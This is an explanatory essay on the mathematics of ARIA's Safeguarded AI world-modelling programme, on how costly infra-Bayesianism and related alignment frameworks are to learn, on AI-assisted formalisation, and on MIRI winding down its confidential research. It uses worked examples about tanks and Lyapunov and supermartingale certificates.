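Engineers can already model a power grid in several mathematical languages, and ARIA explains what each is good for in its notebook on the programme. Differential equations describe quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. Automata describe switches between modes, such as a heater turning on and off. Markov decision processes describe choices with partly random results. Petri nets describe events that happen at the same time and compete for resources. A real grid has all these features, so a model in any one language is likely to leave something out.

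Researchers in the programme's theory strand are looking for a base language that can express all the others and combine models written in them. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis for the database language SQL. The base language should work for systems with finitely or infinitely many states, whether or not they are random. The only limit on the possible states is a technical condition called σ-compactness. The number line meets it because it is the union of the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on.

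ARIA is investing in a kind of Petri net that already covers much of this range. An ordinary Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move them. In a model of gas deliveries, the transition "load" might take an empty truck and 20 full cylinders from the depot and put a loaded truck on the road. In a coloured net, each token carries data, such as the truck's destination and fuel. In a stochastic dynamic coloured net, the fuel can fall continuously while the truck drives, and the truck can break down at random. ARIA's *SDCPNs: A Common Language for Complex Systems* (2026) adds these features one at a time and applies the result to an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory.

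A world model has to represent more than randomness with known odds. An engineer may know that a valve sticks once in a thousand uses but have no idea how customers will react to a price rise. Economists call the second case Knightian uncertainty, and infra-Bayesianism represents it with credal sets. Dalrymple wanted a single mathematical object that combines known odds, unknown odds and processes that may never finish. He pointed out that computer scientists had published one in 2020, and that Kosoy and Appel had independently found nearly the same structure while working on physicalism. This convergence suggests that the structure is a natural one, since the two groups had different aims.

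It is awkward to program with, though, because the order of steps matters. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and also reads a 0 or a 1 from a source that nobody knows anything about. If it reads the source first, the coin matches the number with probability exactly 1/2. If it tosses the coin first, the number could depend on the result of the toss, so the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. In ordinary probability, swapping two unrelated steps makes no difference. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, participants asked whether someone could devise a version where the order doesn't matter.

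### Models as diagrams

The programme is betting that category theory can combine different kinds of model in one framework. Ammann argues for this on the grounds that circuits, Petri nets and hybrid automata (automata with a differential equation for each mode) are all diagrams, meaning collections of objects related by rules.

A small diagram shows why this helps. Two dots labelled "links" and "points", with two arrows from "links" to "points" labelled "start" and "end", describe a small category. Filling it in with data gives a network, with a list of points, a list of links, and the start and end point of each link. Adding a third dot for probabilities, with an arrow to it from "links", gives a Markov chain in the same way, as long as the probabilities on the links leaving each point add up to 1. A Petri net needs four dots, for places, transitions, inputs and outputs, and arrows that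 attach each input and each output to a place and a transition.

Any operation that uses only the drawing works for every model of that type. To join two networks, for example, a programmer lists the points and links of both and declares that certain points are the same. The same method joins two Petri nets at a shared place, such as a depot that appears in both a production model and a delivery model, so a programmer can write the joining code once instead of once per language.

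The recipe doesn't determine how the joined systems will behave. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, developed a general framework for this, and the programme has put it at the centre of its theory. The framework has one kind of arrow for connecting systems into a larger one and another for comparing two systems, for example a detailed model with a simplified one. Libkind and Myers worked out two examples in detail, Petri nets that share places and machines that send each other signals. Myers leads the ARIA project on the framework, and *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) lists Libkind and Spivak, the co-author of *Seven Sketches*, as members of his team.

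### Assumptions and guarantees

Participants at the 2023 workshop also asked whether safety proofs for the parts of a system could yield a proof for the whole. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, April 2026) gave an answer for a wide class of systems. ARIA funded both Capucci and Myers.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a standard technique in the verification of software and machines. For each part, someone states an assumption about what the part will receive and a guarantee about what it will send out. They then prove that the part keeps its guarantee whenever the assumption holds. The simplest parts are Moore machines. Such a machine has a state $s$, receives an input $i$, moves to a new state $u(s,i)$, and shows an output $v(s)$ that depends only on its state. If $\varphi$ means "safe", $\alpha$ is the assumption and $\gamma$ the guarantee,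 the proof has to establish

$$\varphi(s) \text{ and } \alpha(i) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad\quad \varphi(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(v(s)).$$

Suppose a tank passes on half its water each minute. If it holds $s$ litres and receives $i$ litres, it holds $s/2 + i$ a minute later. It is safe up to 20 litres, and its inflow is assumed to be at most 10 litres a minute. A safe tank then holds at most 10 + 10 = 20 litres a minute later, so it stays safe and never sends out more than 10 litres a minute. A second tank passes on a quarter of its water each minute and is safe up to 40 litres. If it starts safe and also receives at most 10 litres a minute, it holds at most 30 + 10 = 40 a minute later. To connect the first tank's outlet to the second tank's inlet, one only has to check that the first tank's guaranteed limit on outflow satisfies the second tank's assumed limit on inflow, and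 both are 10 litres a minute.

Suppose a pump now returns half of the second tank's outflow to the first. Each tank's safety then depends on the other's, but the argument is not circular, because the outflows depend only on the present levels. If both tanks are safe now, the second releases at most 10 litres and the pump returns at most 5. Both tanks will therefore be safe a minute later as long as no more than 5 litres arrive from outside, and the same step can be repeated for every later minute.

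Reasoning this way saves more work as the system grows. A hundred tanks with 20 possible levels each have $20^{100}$ combined states, far too many for any computer to list, but the engineer has to check only the hundred tanks and the connections between them.

Engineers can do all this without category theory, but Capucci and Myers explain in general terms why it works. They show that a machine and a wiring pattern are both lenses. A lens is a pair of maps, one carrying observations outwards and the other carrying inputs inwards. A machine with a safety proof is also a lens, in a category whose objects come with conditions attached. One rule for combining lenses therefore combines the machines and their proofs, and also covers machines that behave at random.

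Another rule transfers proofs from simple models to detailed ones. Suppose a detailed model tracks the hot and cold water in the first tank separately. Adding the two volumes always gives the level in the simple model, so the proof that the level stays below 20 litres also applies to the detailed model.

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace "safe" and "unsafe" with a number that measures how far the system is from where it should be. If the number tends to fall by itself, it is called a Lyapunov function. Let $x$ be the gap between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose the gap changes at the rate $-x + a$, where $a$ is a disturbance such as a draught. Then $x^2$ changes at the rate

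$$2x(-x + a) = -2x^2 + 2xa \;\le\; a^2 - x^2.$$

It falls whenever the gap is larger than the disturbance, so in the long run the gap can't stay above the largest disturbance.

Suppose the first room's gap also disturbs a second room, whose own gap $y$ changes at the rate $-y + x$. By the same calculation, $y^2$ changes at a rate of at most $x^2 - y^2$. Adding the two limits gives $a^2 - y^2$. The $x^2$ has cancelled, so the sum no longer shows that the first room settles down. The problem goes away if we give the second room half the weight, since $x^2 + y^2/2$ changes at a rate of at most

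$$a^2 - \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2.$$

Capucci and Myers track how much of the decline each connection uses up, which they call its slack. Proofs of this kind don't combine automatically, because someone has to check that enough of the decline is left. This part of the theory also falls outside their general method, so they had to construct it separately.

The programme has not unified its mathematics as far as it wants to. According to a March discussion on Category Theory Zulip (2026), the original framework suits systems whose parts share one clock, but systems whose parts run on separate clocks need a different structure. Power grids and supply chains have many parts that run on separate clocks.

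### A certificate for a tank

A guarantee about a random system is usually an upper limit on a probability. Suppose that each minute the level in a tank rises one step with probability 0.4 or falls one step with probability 0.6. The level starts at 0, a mark partway up the wall, and the tank overflows at level 10. A guarantee for this tank would be an upper limit on the probability that it ever overflows.

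The certificate is the function

$$V(x) = 1.5^{\,x-10},$$

which is 1 at the overflow level and gets smaller as the level $x$ falls. A rise multiplies $V$ by 1.5 and a fall divides it by 1.5, so its average value a minute later is

$$\left(0.4 \times 1.5 + \frac{0.6}{1.5}\right) V(x) = (0.6 + 0.4)\,V(x) = V(x).$$

The average of $V$ stays at its starting value, $1.5^{-10}$, or about 0.017. If we run many such tanks and stop each one when it overflows, $V$ is 1 for every tank that has overflowed and more than 0 for the rest, so the average can't be smaller than the proportion that have overflowed. The chance of ever overflowing is therefore at most about 1.7%.

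Simulation couldn't prove this, because a tank that hasn't overflowed when the simulation ends might still do so later. The certificate covers all times and every level, and checking it takes only one line of arithmetic.

The argument also works if $V$ falls on average, in which case mathematicians call it a supermartingale. If the level rises with probability $p$, the multiplier is $2/3 + 5p/6$, which is at most 1 whenever $p$ is at most 0.4. So the same certificate still proves the 1.7% limit if nobody knows $p$ and it changes every minute, as long as $p$ never exceeds 0.4.

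Finding $V$ was easy here. One can guess that it has the form $r^{x-10}$ and solve $0.4r + 0.6/r = 1$, which gives $r = 1.5$ (or 1, which is useless). For a grid with thousands of variables, no one could guess the form. Ammann describes a newer approach in which an AI system trains a neural network to serve as the certificate. The checker only has to verify that the resulting function meets the conditions, regardless of how it was trained.

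Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA project that applies supermartingales to claims in temporal logic, such as "every alarm eventually gets a response". Capucci and Myers hope to include such claims in their framework by connecting the system to an automaton that tracks whether the claim holds.

### A proof about the wrong tank

Real tanks have a bottom. If it is at level 0, an empty tank stays empty when the model above would have let the level fall further. The level can then no longer keep drifting away from the overflow point, and occasionally it rises many times in a row. The tank is now certain to overflow eventually, after about 800 minutes on average. The proof of 1.7% was valid only for the model above, in which the tank has no bottom.

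A checker with the corrected model would reject the certificate because $V$ rises on average at level 0, where its average value a minute later is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.2 times its present value. But a person has to notice that the original model leaves out the bottom, because the checker can't detect the omission.

Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised this objection with Dalrymple, saying that a world model seemed only to move his uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple replied that it moves the uncertainty to a place where people can deal with it. The best engineering designs and the proofs that they are safe may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but the proofs rest on scientific laws, which are short enough for people to check. He thinks that thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI help, could audit the laws that matter for infrastructure,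 since physicists have tested them far beyond the scales at which infrastructure operates.

He also said that critics expect too much of a world model. It has to support proofs of limits, for example that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it doesn't have to predict the weather in 15 years' time. Neural networks can help with the calculations, because checking a proposed solution to a differential equation is much easier than finding one.

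This is a good reply where the risk comes mainly from physics. But the problem with the tank's missing bottom was that the modeller left out a fact about one particular tank, not that anyone lacked scientific knowledge. A supply chain involves thousands of such facts about warehouses, contracts and habits. People's behaviour is even harder to model, as Dalrymple and his co-authors accepted in their 2024 position paper. His original criteria for choosing applications reduce the problem by favouring areas that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small initial differences don't affect the outcome too much. The approach is plausible in those areas, but an advanced AI would be most dangerous elsewhere.

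The programme also has practical measures against bad models. Ammann accepts that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. She also wants monitors that compare incoming data with the model while a system runs. A monitor on the tank could raise the alarm when the level stopped at 0 several times in a row, probably well before the tank overflowed.

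### What existed in late 2026

In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 marked active and seven closed. Kosoy's learning theory project was among those closed. The programme had narrowed its theory work in autumn 2025. Baez, who helped invent some of the mathematics but isn't part of the programme, described the new plan in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025). The plan kept three things: Libkind and Myers's framework, a software core for programming with category theory, and a set of example applications, including coloured Petri nets.

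The theory strand's main product is supposed to be a single book-length definition of the modelling languages. Baez reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write about 300 pages by September 2026, and in mid-2026 Dalrymple still expected the document in September. ARIA's programme page did not mention it on 23 November. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the page didn't mention the programme's proof database or modelling software either. The 2025 paper by Libkind and Myers and the 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers already contain parts of the theory.

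An ordinary database can reject an entry that breaks a rule, such as a date of birth in the future. The designers of Kolm, the proof database, want it to check proofs in the same way, a piece at a time, while large numbers of AI agents add to them. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the code was on GitHub but "very, very early". The plan is for Kolm to accept theorems already verified by Lean, a widely used proof checker, and to let Lean users call on Kolm. Ammann's requirements include a separate copy for each agent, so that none has to wait for the others, and a way to merge their work that identifies which rule a conflict breaks.

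CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is further along, since people can already use it online to build scientific models together. According to *ACT for modeling*, its developers are adding ideas from Libkind and Myers's framework and intend it for scientists in general. That makes it the most likely way for outsiders to benefit from the theory without studying it. The programme's notebook also describes alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which programs are diagrams.

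None of this was yet a working tool for proving that real infrastructure is safe. Dalrymple said in mid-2026 that the world-modelling side had nothing for people to try, but was on schedule to produce useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme ends. Application teams have meanwhile built models by other means. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

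### Which parts are custom

Most of the ingredients were in wide use before the programme began. Differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets, Lyapunov functions, assume-guarantee reasoning and category theory all have large literatures. The stochastic Petri nets came from research on air traffic safety. Spivak and others had already used lenses and wiring diagrams to describe connected machines. A supporter of the programme, commenting on *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), wrote that much of the work is combining existing things and that "the innovative part is mostly in doing all of it at once".

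The custom part is the general theory that connects them. Libkind and Myers describe a collection of systems as a "symmetric monoidal loose right module" over a double category, a phrase that few mathematicians outside this area would recognise. Some of the vocabulary is still changing. For example, Capucci and Myers use "tangency" for what Myers earlier called a "doctrine of dynamical systems".

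How much of this a user needs depends on the task. Anyone who can multiply can check the certificate for the tank, and an engineer can check the two connected tanks with school algebra. To be sure that the rule for combining certificates is sound for every kind of system it covers, a user has to learn the custom theory or trust the small group of people who know it.

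## What it costs to learn and extend these frameworks

A framework's entry cost is the time and prior mathematics a newcomer needs to use or judge it. Nobody has measured this for any of the three frameworks, but there is plenty of testimony about infra-Bayesianism, whose own supporters complained publicly about how hard it was to learn.

### Prerequisites

Logical induction is probably the easiest of the three to start learning. A reader needs formal logic and a little complexity theory, which many computer science students learn as undergraduates. The rest of the definition is about traders and prices.

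Infra-Bayesianism requires more mathematics, mainly because an agent's history can go on forever. A credal set for a single coin is a range of numbers, but for endless sequences of actions and observations it is a set in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Saying that this set contains its limits requires first defining what it means for two distributions to be close. In March 2022, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, Abram Demski advertised for someone who could explain the theory better. Applicants had to be able to follow all the mathematics, chiefly topology (the general study of closeness and limits), measure theory (the basis of modern probability), functional analysis (roughly, linear algebra in infinitely many dimensions) and convex analysis.

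That is enough to read the theory. For people who want to contribute to it, Kosoy published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023), named after the wider research plan that includes infra-Bayesianism. It has 15 textbooks on mathematics and AI theory, then six papers and a video course on reinforcement learning, and finally the work on agent foundations and infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy recommends particular chapters of most of the books, and says she hasn't read all of them cover to cover. If the chapters took 40 hours a book, which is quick for graduate texts, the books alone would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time study. A mathematics PhD student would already know several of the books. The logical induction paper is only bonus material, so a newcomer can work on infra-Bayesianism without knowing logical induction.

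ARIA's mathematics requires category theory. An introduction such as Fong and Spivak's covers the basics, but Libkind and Myers's theory also uses double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. Few people have reported how long this takes to learn, since most of the theory's developers were already category theorists.

Even professional mathematicians in nearby fields have to work to learn these frameworks. The category theorist Morgan Rogers passed Demski's advertisement on to colleagues, and in *Infrabayesianism* (2022) told them that AI safety had a few very advanced frameworks that only a small number of people could use. Rogers hoped to get to know infrabayesianism better "eventually".

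Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers a different piece of MIRI's mathematics, a 2015 paper on proof-checking software that can reason about its own proofs. One external reviewer gave a rare outside estimate, guessing that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer thought the paper was "exceptionally well-written", but the work needed both metamathematics and software skills at a level where either is rare. The reviewer thought universities could train a few such people a year but mostly steered them towards more fashionable topics.

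### Readers who gave up

When Demski wrote his advertisement, he thought infra-Bayesianism very promising, largely because it offers guarantees about decisions, while logical induction offers them only about predictions. But several people had told him that they "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and he was tempted to call this "a near-universal experience". He had worked carefully through the first three posts, which have a combined reading time of 82 minutes according to LessWrong's index page, and had gone back to his notes more than once. He still couldn't apply the ideas with confidence in his own research. He had been publishing on neighbouring problems for a decade, so a lack of background probably doesn't explain his difficulty.

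One reply came from someone with a background in mathematics who had once been excited about rigorous work on alignment. They had given up on the write-ups too, and said that for anyone who didn't already know what the theory was about, "it's not clear it's worth one's time". This is a particular problem with custom frameworks, because a newcomer to infra-Bayesianism has to do much of the work of learning it before they can tell whether it is worth learning, while a student struggling with measure theory already knows that thousands of people have found it useful.

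David Matolcsi learned infra-Bayesianism well enough to construct his own examples testing the limits of infra-Bayesian learning. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he concluded that the general guarantees anyone could then prove were "pretty weak", but that the theory might plausibly bring researchers closer to better ones. Appel and Kosoy published their regret bounds two years later.

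Another reader of the advertisement had read four of the posts and then forgotten about them. On returning to them, the reader assumed they described an established theory, searched for conference talks on it, and realised only after finding none that the posts were the original research. After more reading, the reader still couldn't explain in words what an inframeasure was.

Someone answered with a good plain account of infradistributions as sets of probability distributions plus a sound way of updating them. But where they should have explained why one can't just update each distribution separately, they wrote "reasons i am forgetting". Another reply supplied the reason, which is the inconsistent plan in the urn example. Evidently even people who understand the theory well enough to teach it can forget central parts when they don't use them.

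A reader who worked on similar problems contrasted infra-Bayesianism with logical induction. The reader had forgotten or never understood some technical parts of the logical induction paper, but its short version or a talk was enough to grasp the main idea. The reader wanted a similar explanation of infra-Bayesianism, 5 to 15 pages long, that fell between the informal introductions and the full sequence. This reader hadn't yet tried the technical posts, so the comparison is of how the two theories look from outside, but it fits how the theories are built. The logical induction criterion can be stated in one sentence about traders and money, and most of the difficulty is in proofs that a reader can skip, while in infra-Bayesianism the difficulty starts with the definition of a hypothesis.

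Some of the cost came from the presentation. One commenter thought Filan's podcast interview with Kosoy was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. Others liked the theory without following it. In a review posted under Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction, a reader called the sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020, "without actually understanding it".

All this is weak evidence of how much effort the frameworks take to learn. The advertisement began by saying that people give up, which encouraged others who had given up to agree. People who found the posts easy had little reason to reply, and people who had lost interest probably never saw it. Nobody reported how many hours they had spent or took a test. There is also no comparison group, and plenty of people would say the same about a graduate textbook on functional analysis. The replies do show that some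 sympathetic readers with mathematical training tried and stopped.

### Five years of rewrites

The first expository rewrite appeared in January 2021, five months after the original posts. By October 2024, LessWrong's index listed at least ten introductions, including essays, exercises, a podcast and two sets of videos.

Diffractor preferred that people learn from the exercises, arguing that they remember mathematics better when they prove it themselves and that "slogging through the old posts" was a poor way to learn. But the problems were uneven in difficulty, and improving them required someone to work through the whole set and report back, which few people did. Diffractor was also writing a "living textbook" that would change as the theory did. When a reader asked for a public version to include in a curriculum, Diffractor suggested the exercises instead.

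Explaining how a framework worked didn't always show why it was useful. A reader of Thomas Larsen's *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) noted that its examples all came from decision theory and asked for a case in which infra-Bayesianism led to better beliefs. The reader wondered whether, without such a case, the advantage was "just that infra-Bayesianism is more beautiful".

John Wentworth suspected that much of the difficulty was unnecessary. In *$500 Bounty/Contest* (2023), he offered a prize for an explanation in the language of game theory, because he thought the theory's developers were rederiving "a bunch of game theory" in terms of measures and convex sets. On his reading, the agent plays against an adversary that picks the environment and wants the agent to do badly. Convexity then means that the adversary can also use any random mixture of its options. For example, if it can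 use a coin that lands heads 30% of the time or one that lands heads 45% of the time, it can pick between them with equal odds and get heads 37.5% of the time. According to a commenter, Kosoy had said in person that this view basically works.

Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayes, and other people added $980. In *Result of the Bounty/Contest to Explain Infra-Bayes* (2023), he reported that no entry had done exactly what he asked. He paid 75% of the money, $1,110, to Matolcsi for an explanation without mathematics. Wentworth thought it was the best conceptual account so far and said it had given him a decent intuitive idea of the theory, but it didn't translate between that intuition and the formulas, which was what he had wanted it to do.

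*Untangling Infrabayesianism* (2023), by a writer called Lorxus, is a 28-page rewrite of the mathematics that replaces much of the original notation. Lorxus thought that notation "frequently unclear, unintuitive, or just plain lacking" and told readers that not knowing it would be an advantage. The rewrite still assumed some topology, linear algebra and measure theory. One reader who knew only the linear algebra asked whether the heavy mathematics was necessary, and summarized the theory as keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding those that the evidence rules out, and acting on the worst case among the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong but couldn't tell why. The summary leaves out what the agent would have earned in the branches that didn't happen, and the urn example shows that the agent needs this to keep to its plan.

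Rewrites by people outside the original team can introduce errors. Lorxus gave an argument for one of the prerequisites, that no sensible measure can assign a size to every subset of an interval, but another reader found that the argument didn't work as stated. Lorxus agreed, and thought they had mixed up two versions of the proof. That result is standard and has many correct accounts in print, but a newcomer would find a similar mistake about infradistributions much harder to catch.

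Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* came out between May and December 2025. MIRI first commissioned the work, and Gelb continued it at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), the group Kosoy leads. Gelb spends a whole part on ordinary reinforcement learning before introducing credal sets. By LessWrong's estimates, her five main posts take 79 minutes to read, about as long as the three that Demski studied. Her proofs take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the 2020 proofs, but she covers less. A reader of her first post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, called it the best explanation they had seen. That post contains little of the difficult mathematics, so the comment is weak evidence of how well the later posts explain it.

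Diffractor and Vanessa now have a notice at the top of their own introduction advising newcomers to read Gelb instead, because the 2020 sequence "uses obsolete notation" and they didn't write it for teaching. They add that it still contains some results found nowhere else, so a specialist has to learn the old notation too. The introduction they recommend was completed more than five years after the theory appeared.

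### When the definitions change

In 2020, the basic objects of the theory were sets of sa-measures, a version of a-measures in which some of the probabilities can be negative. Gelb's introduction doesn't require them and uses "supracontributions" instead. Connecting the old results to the new ones therefore requires translating between the two sets of terms. For example, in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, Gelb matches one of her results to a proposition in the 2020 posts and then expands its proof.

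The changes were mostly improvements. Diffractor reported that the infinite reward for false predictions in Newcomb's problem had begun as a "weird hack that happens to work" and later followed naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. Diffractor also thought a fresh explanation of many of the later posts would be better than the existing one. But such improvements make what earlier readers learned and earlier teachers wrote less useful. When a commenter urged Lorxus to write an explanation in very simple words, Lorxus wasn't sure it made sense "now that the foundations have been changed a bunch".

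Rough arithmetic shows why few people write good introductions to a changing theory. Suppose an introduction takes 300 hours to write and saves each serious reader 30 hours. Ten readers would then save as much time as the writer spent. A textbook on measure theory reaches ten readers almost at once and stays useful for decades. But if a custom framework attracts four serious readers a year and its definitions change after two years, the introduction saves 240 hours, 60 fewer than it took to write.

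Learners face a similar calculation: spending 400 hours on a theory is reasonable if they will use it for ten years, but much less so if half of it will be out of date in two. It therefore makes sense for each learner to wait until the definitions settle. But if everyone waits, the theory may keep changing for longer, because definitions settle partly through new people using them and finding out which ones are awkward. Logical induction mostly avoids this problem because its criterion was already usable in the 2016 paper, and someone who learned it then can still use it.

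### Training and hiring

Besides relying on written introductions, Kosoy and her colleagues invited people to join the work. In 2020, Diffractor invited readers with the right mathematics to a group reading of the posts and promised "a lot of shovel-ready work". Someone later asked whether the 2022 advertisement had led to a hire and whether that person had produced anything, and the answer was "Yes", without further details. Kosoy's list of posts also includes a search for a mathematician in April 2022 and a prize that September with a "fast track" into research.

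Kosoy also taught on MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering alignment research. In *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023), she reported that one of her scholars from the winter 2022 cohort held a long-term position working on her agenda. She didn't say how many scholars there had been, so the retention rate is unknown. A planned internship in Israel fell through because of the war. She gave lectures for a later cohort and released them as *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024).

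Kosoy's plan for her own mentorship programme is the best indication of what it takes to extend the theory. In *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (2025), she described a typical applicant as a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. Applicants had to have proved original, non-trivial theorems and to pass a test. She expected to accept two to four people for three months, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop. The typical project would be to explain an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or with more rigour, "possibly proving some basic mathematical results". So even with this background and three months of personal teaching, Kosoy expected participants mainly to fill in ideas she already had.

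She couldn't get funding, so the programme didn't take place. A separate course for people who lacked the background did run. Its organisers released the recordings as *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* (2025), but they had no plans to repeat the course.

Some newcomers did original work. LessWrong's index lists research posts on infra-Bayesian bargaining by Hannah Gabor in 2024 and on a new version of infra-Bayesian physicalism by Marcus Ogren in 2025. Gergely Szucs published a short piece from a MATS research sprint in February 2023 and a long one on quantum mechanics a year later, then helped organise the statistical learning course.

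CORAL's permanent team was still only Kosoy and Appel, who had written the original posts, when Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*. She warned that they might not find a suitable person, or that the person they hired might not be skilled enough. The request raised no money. The group's work had cost about $400,000 in the year before the request.

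The difficulty of learning the framework explains only part of this. The 2025 programme and the third position both lacked money, and a framework with an easy introduction would have had the same trouble. But the difficulty and the lack of money probably make each other worse. A funder who can't judge the mathematics has less reason to pay for training in it, and without training, few people become able to judge it. Training also takes time from the people best placed to do the research. Kosoy, who is half of the permanent team, meant to do most of the mentoring herself, and she can't prove theorems during the weeks she spends teaching.

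### Cheaper proofs

Most of this testimony dates from before AI systems became good at mathematics. In 2026, they solved dozens of open problems, including some of the most famous in mathematics. Formalisation, writing out mathematics so that a computer can check every step, also takes much less effort than it did. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics*, it now extends to category theory, the field closest to ARIA's mathematics, and statistical learning theory, the field closest to infra-Bayesianism.

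*Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (Freer, 2026) gives a sense of the work involved. De Finetti's theorem, a classic result about infinite sequences and probability measures, says that if the order of an endless series of coin tosses makes no difference to its probability, the series behaves like tosses of a single coin of unknown bias. Freer formalised three different proofs of it in three months, using Claude and GPT models extensively and producing more than 42,000 lines in all. All three proofs had to reach the same intermediate statement before a shared final step, so each was a check on the others. The project needed much the same kind of mathematical background that readers of infra-Bayesianism found hard.

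The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contains 354 theorems of ordinary learning theory, all with complete, computer-checked proofs. An AI system did most of the searching for proofs, guided by people who set the scope with an outline of 42 linked items. The search also produced mathematics that wasn't in the outline, including a correction to a 2024 paper. An AI system with good definitions can therefore do more than fill in expected proofs, though here a person had first laid out what the theory would be about.

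A custom framework differs from an open problem because its builder also has to choose the definitions. A famous conjecture already has fixed definitions and settled importance, so a proof completes the job. In a lecture on automated proof, *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, Stoskopf (2026) makes a related distinction between proving one self-contained theorem, which is what most benchmarks test, and formalising a 20-page text. Someone building a framework must decide what a hypothesis should be before there is a text to formalise. Even if an AI system proved a thousand theorems about sa-measures, Kosoy and Appel could still use credal sets in their conference paper and leave sa-measures out.

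The external reviewer of MIRI's 2015 paper had already made this distinction, writing that the implementation would take people with the right background less than a year, but that "the conceptual design decisions are the less predictable part". Suppose a project takes ten months, with six spent on proofs and four on deciding what to prove. If AI makes the proofs twenty times faster, the project still takes 4.3 months, nearly all of it spent deciding what to prove.

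That probably understates the help. Researchers often find out that a definition is bad by trying to prove things with it, and if each attempt takes a day instead of two months, they can try far more definitions. Diffractor found the better version of the infinite-reward trick by working out a lot of mathematics, not by thinking about definitions in the abstract. Faster proofs help less with judging relevance, such as whether a theorem about credal sets applies to a real AI system, because that depends on facts about AI systems that aren't in the theorem.

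### AI tutors and AI users

AI may help learners more than it helps experts. The reader who wanted to know what was wrong with their summary of infra-Bayesianism had to post a question and hope that a specialist would answer. An AI tutor can respond at once, at the reader's level, and make up as many small examples as the reader wants. It can also translate between the 2020 and 2025 notations. If AI help cuts the time needed to write an introduction from 300 hours to 30, a single serious reader is enough to justify writing one, even if the definitions change the following year.

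It is uncertain how well AI tutoring works for a custom framework. An AI system can learn measure theory from many good textbooks, but infra-Bayesianism has only a few dozen posts, some of which use definitions that their authors have abandoned. A tutor could easily mix the old version with the new, and a beginner wouldn't notice. Someone who knows the theory has to check what the tutor teaches, and for the less standard parts that may mean Kosoy or Appel. A formal version of the theory would help because a computer could then reject false statements about it, but the computer couldn't catch misleading explanations of what the statements mean.

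The new tools also take time to learn. In *Embracing AI and Formalization*, the mathematician Jarod Alper points out that most of his colleagues already have too little time for research, and asks where they will find the time to learn Lean or machine learning.

ARIA has done the most to plan for this change. Ammann wants its modelling languages to suit a time when "the heaviest users are AI agents rather than humans". The supporting software would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, because AI agents can search and combine these more easily. If that works, hardly anyone will need to learn double categories to use the results. An engineer could describe a supply chain in ordinary language and diagrams, AI agents would write the formal model and the proofs, and a small program would check them.

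The engineer would still have to judge whether the model describes the real supply chain, as with the tank whose model had no bottom. Ammann's planned auditing tools can reduce how much people have to learn before they start only if people can understand a model's assumptions without learning the framework that expresses them. That seems achievable for assumptions about a tank's capacity or a truck's range. It is harder for an assumption about how two kinds of model fit together, which an engineer may not be able to state without category theory.

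## Who gave up the frameworks, who kept them and why

An organisation can give up a framework by no longer employing the people who develop it, a funder by no longer paying for it, and a researcher by turning to something else. They may drop the mathematics, the plan behind it, or only the budget. MIRI parted with its whole agent foundations team, but members carried on with much the same research elsewhere. ARIA changed its plan and kept most of the mathematics. It also matters whether the people who made the decision had learned the framework, since few people can judge one they haven't learned.

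### MIRI's confidential programme

MIRI's frankest admission of failure was about a separate line of research, not logical induction or infra-Bayesianism. Its leaders began this research in 2017, mostly in confidence, alongside the public work on agent foundations. MIRI (2020) described them as "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Nate Soares, the executive director, hoped to find a practical way to build AI that people could align, without gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting them repeatedly to reduce their errors.

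At the end of 2019, MIRI's leaders thought they were making "steady progress" but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

He stopped partly because he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, since someone would eventually build a very capable AI whether or not anyone knew how to align it. In the earlier worked example, a short time horizon was a reason to stay, because the researcher produced something useful every year. But it is a reason to stop a project that is useful only when it is finished. If such a project needs ten more years and the deadline is in five, it won't be useful in time, however good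 the theory is.

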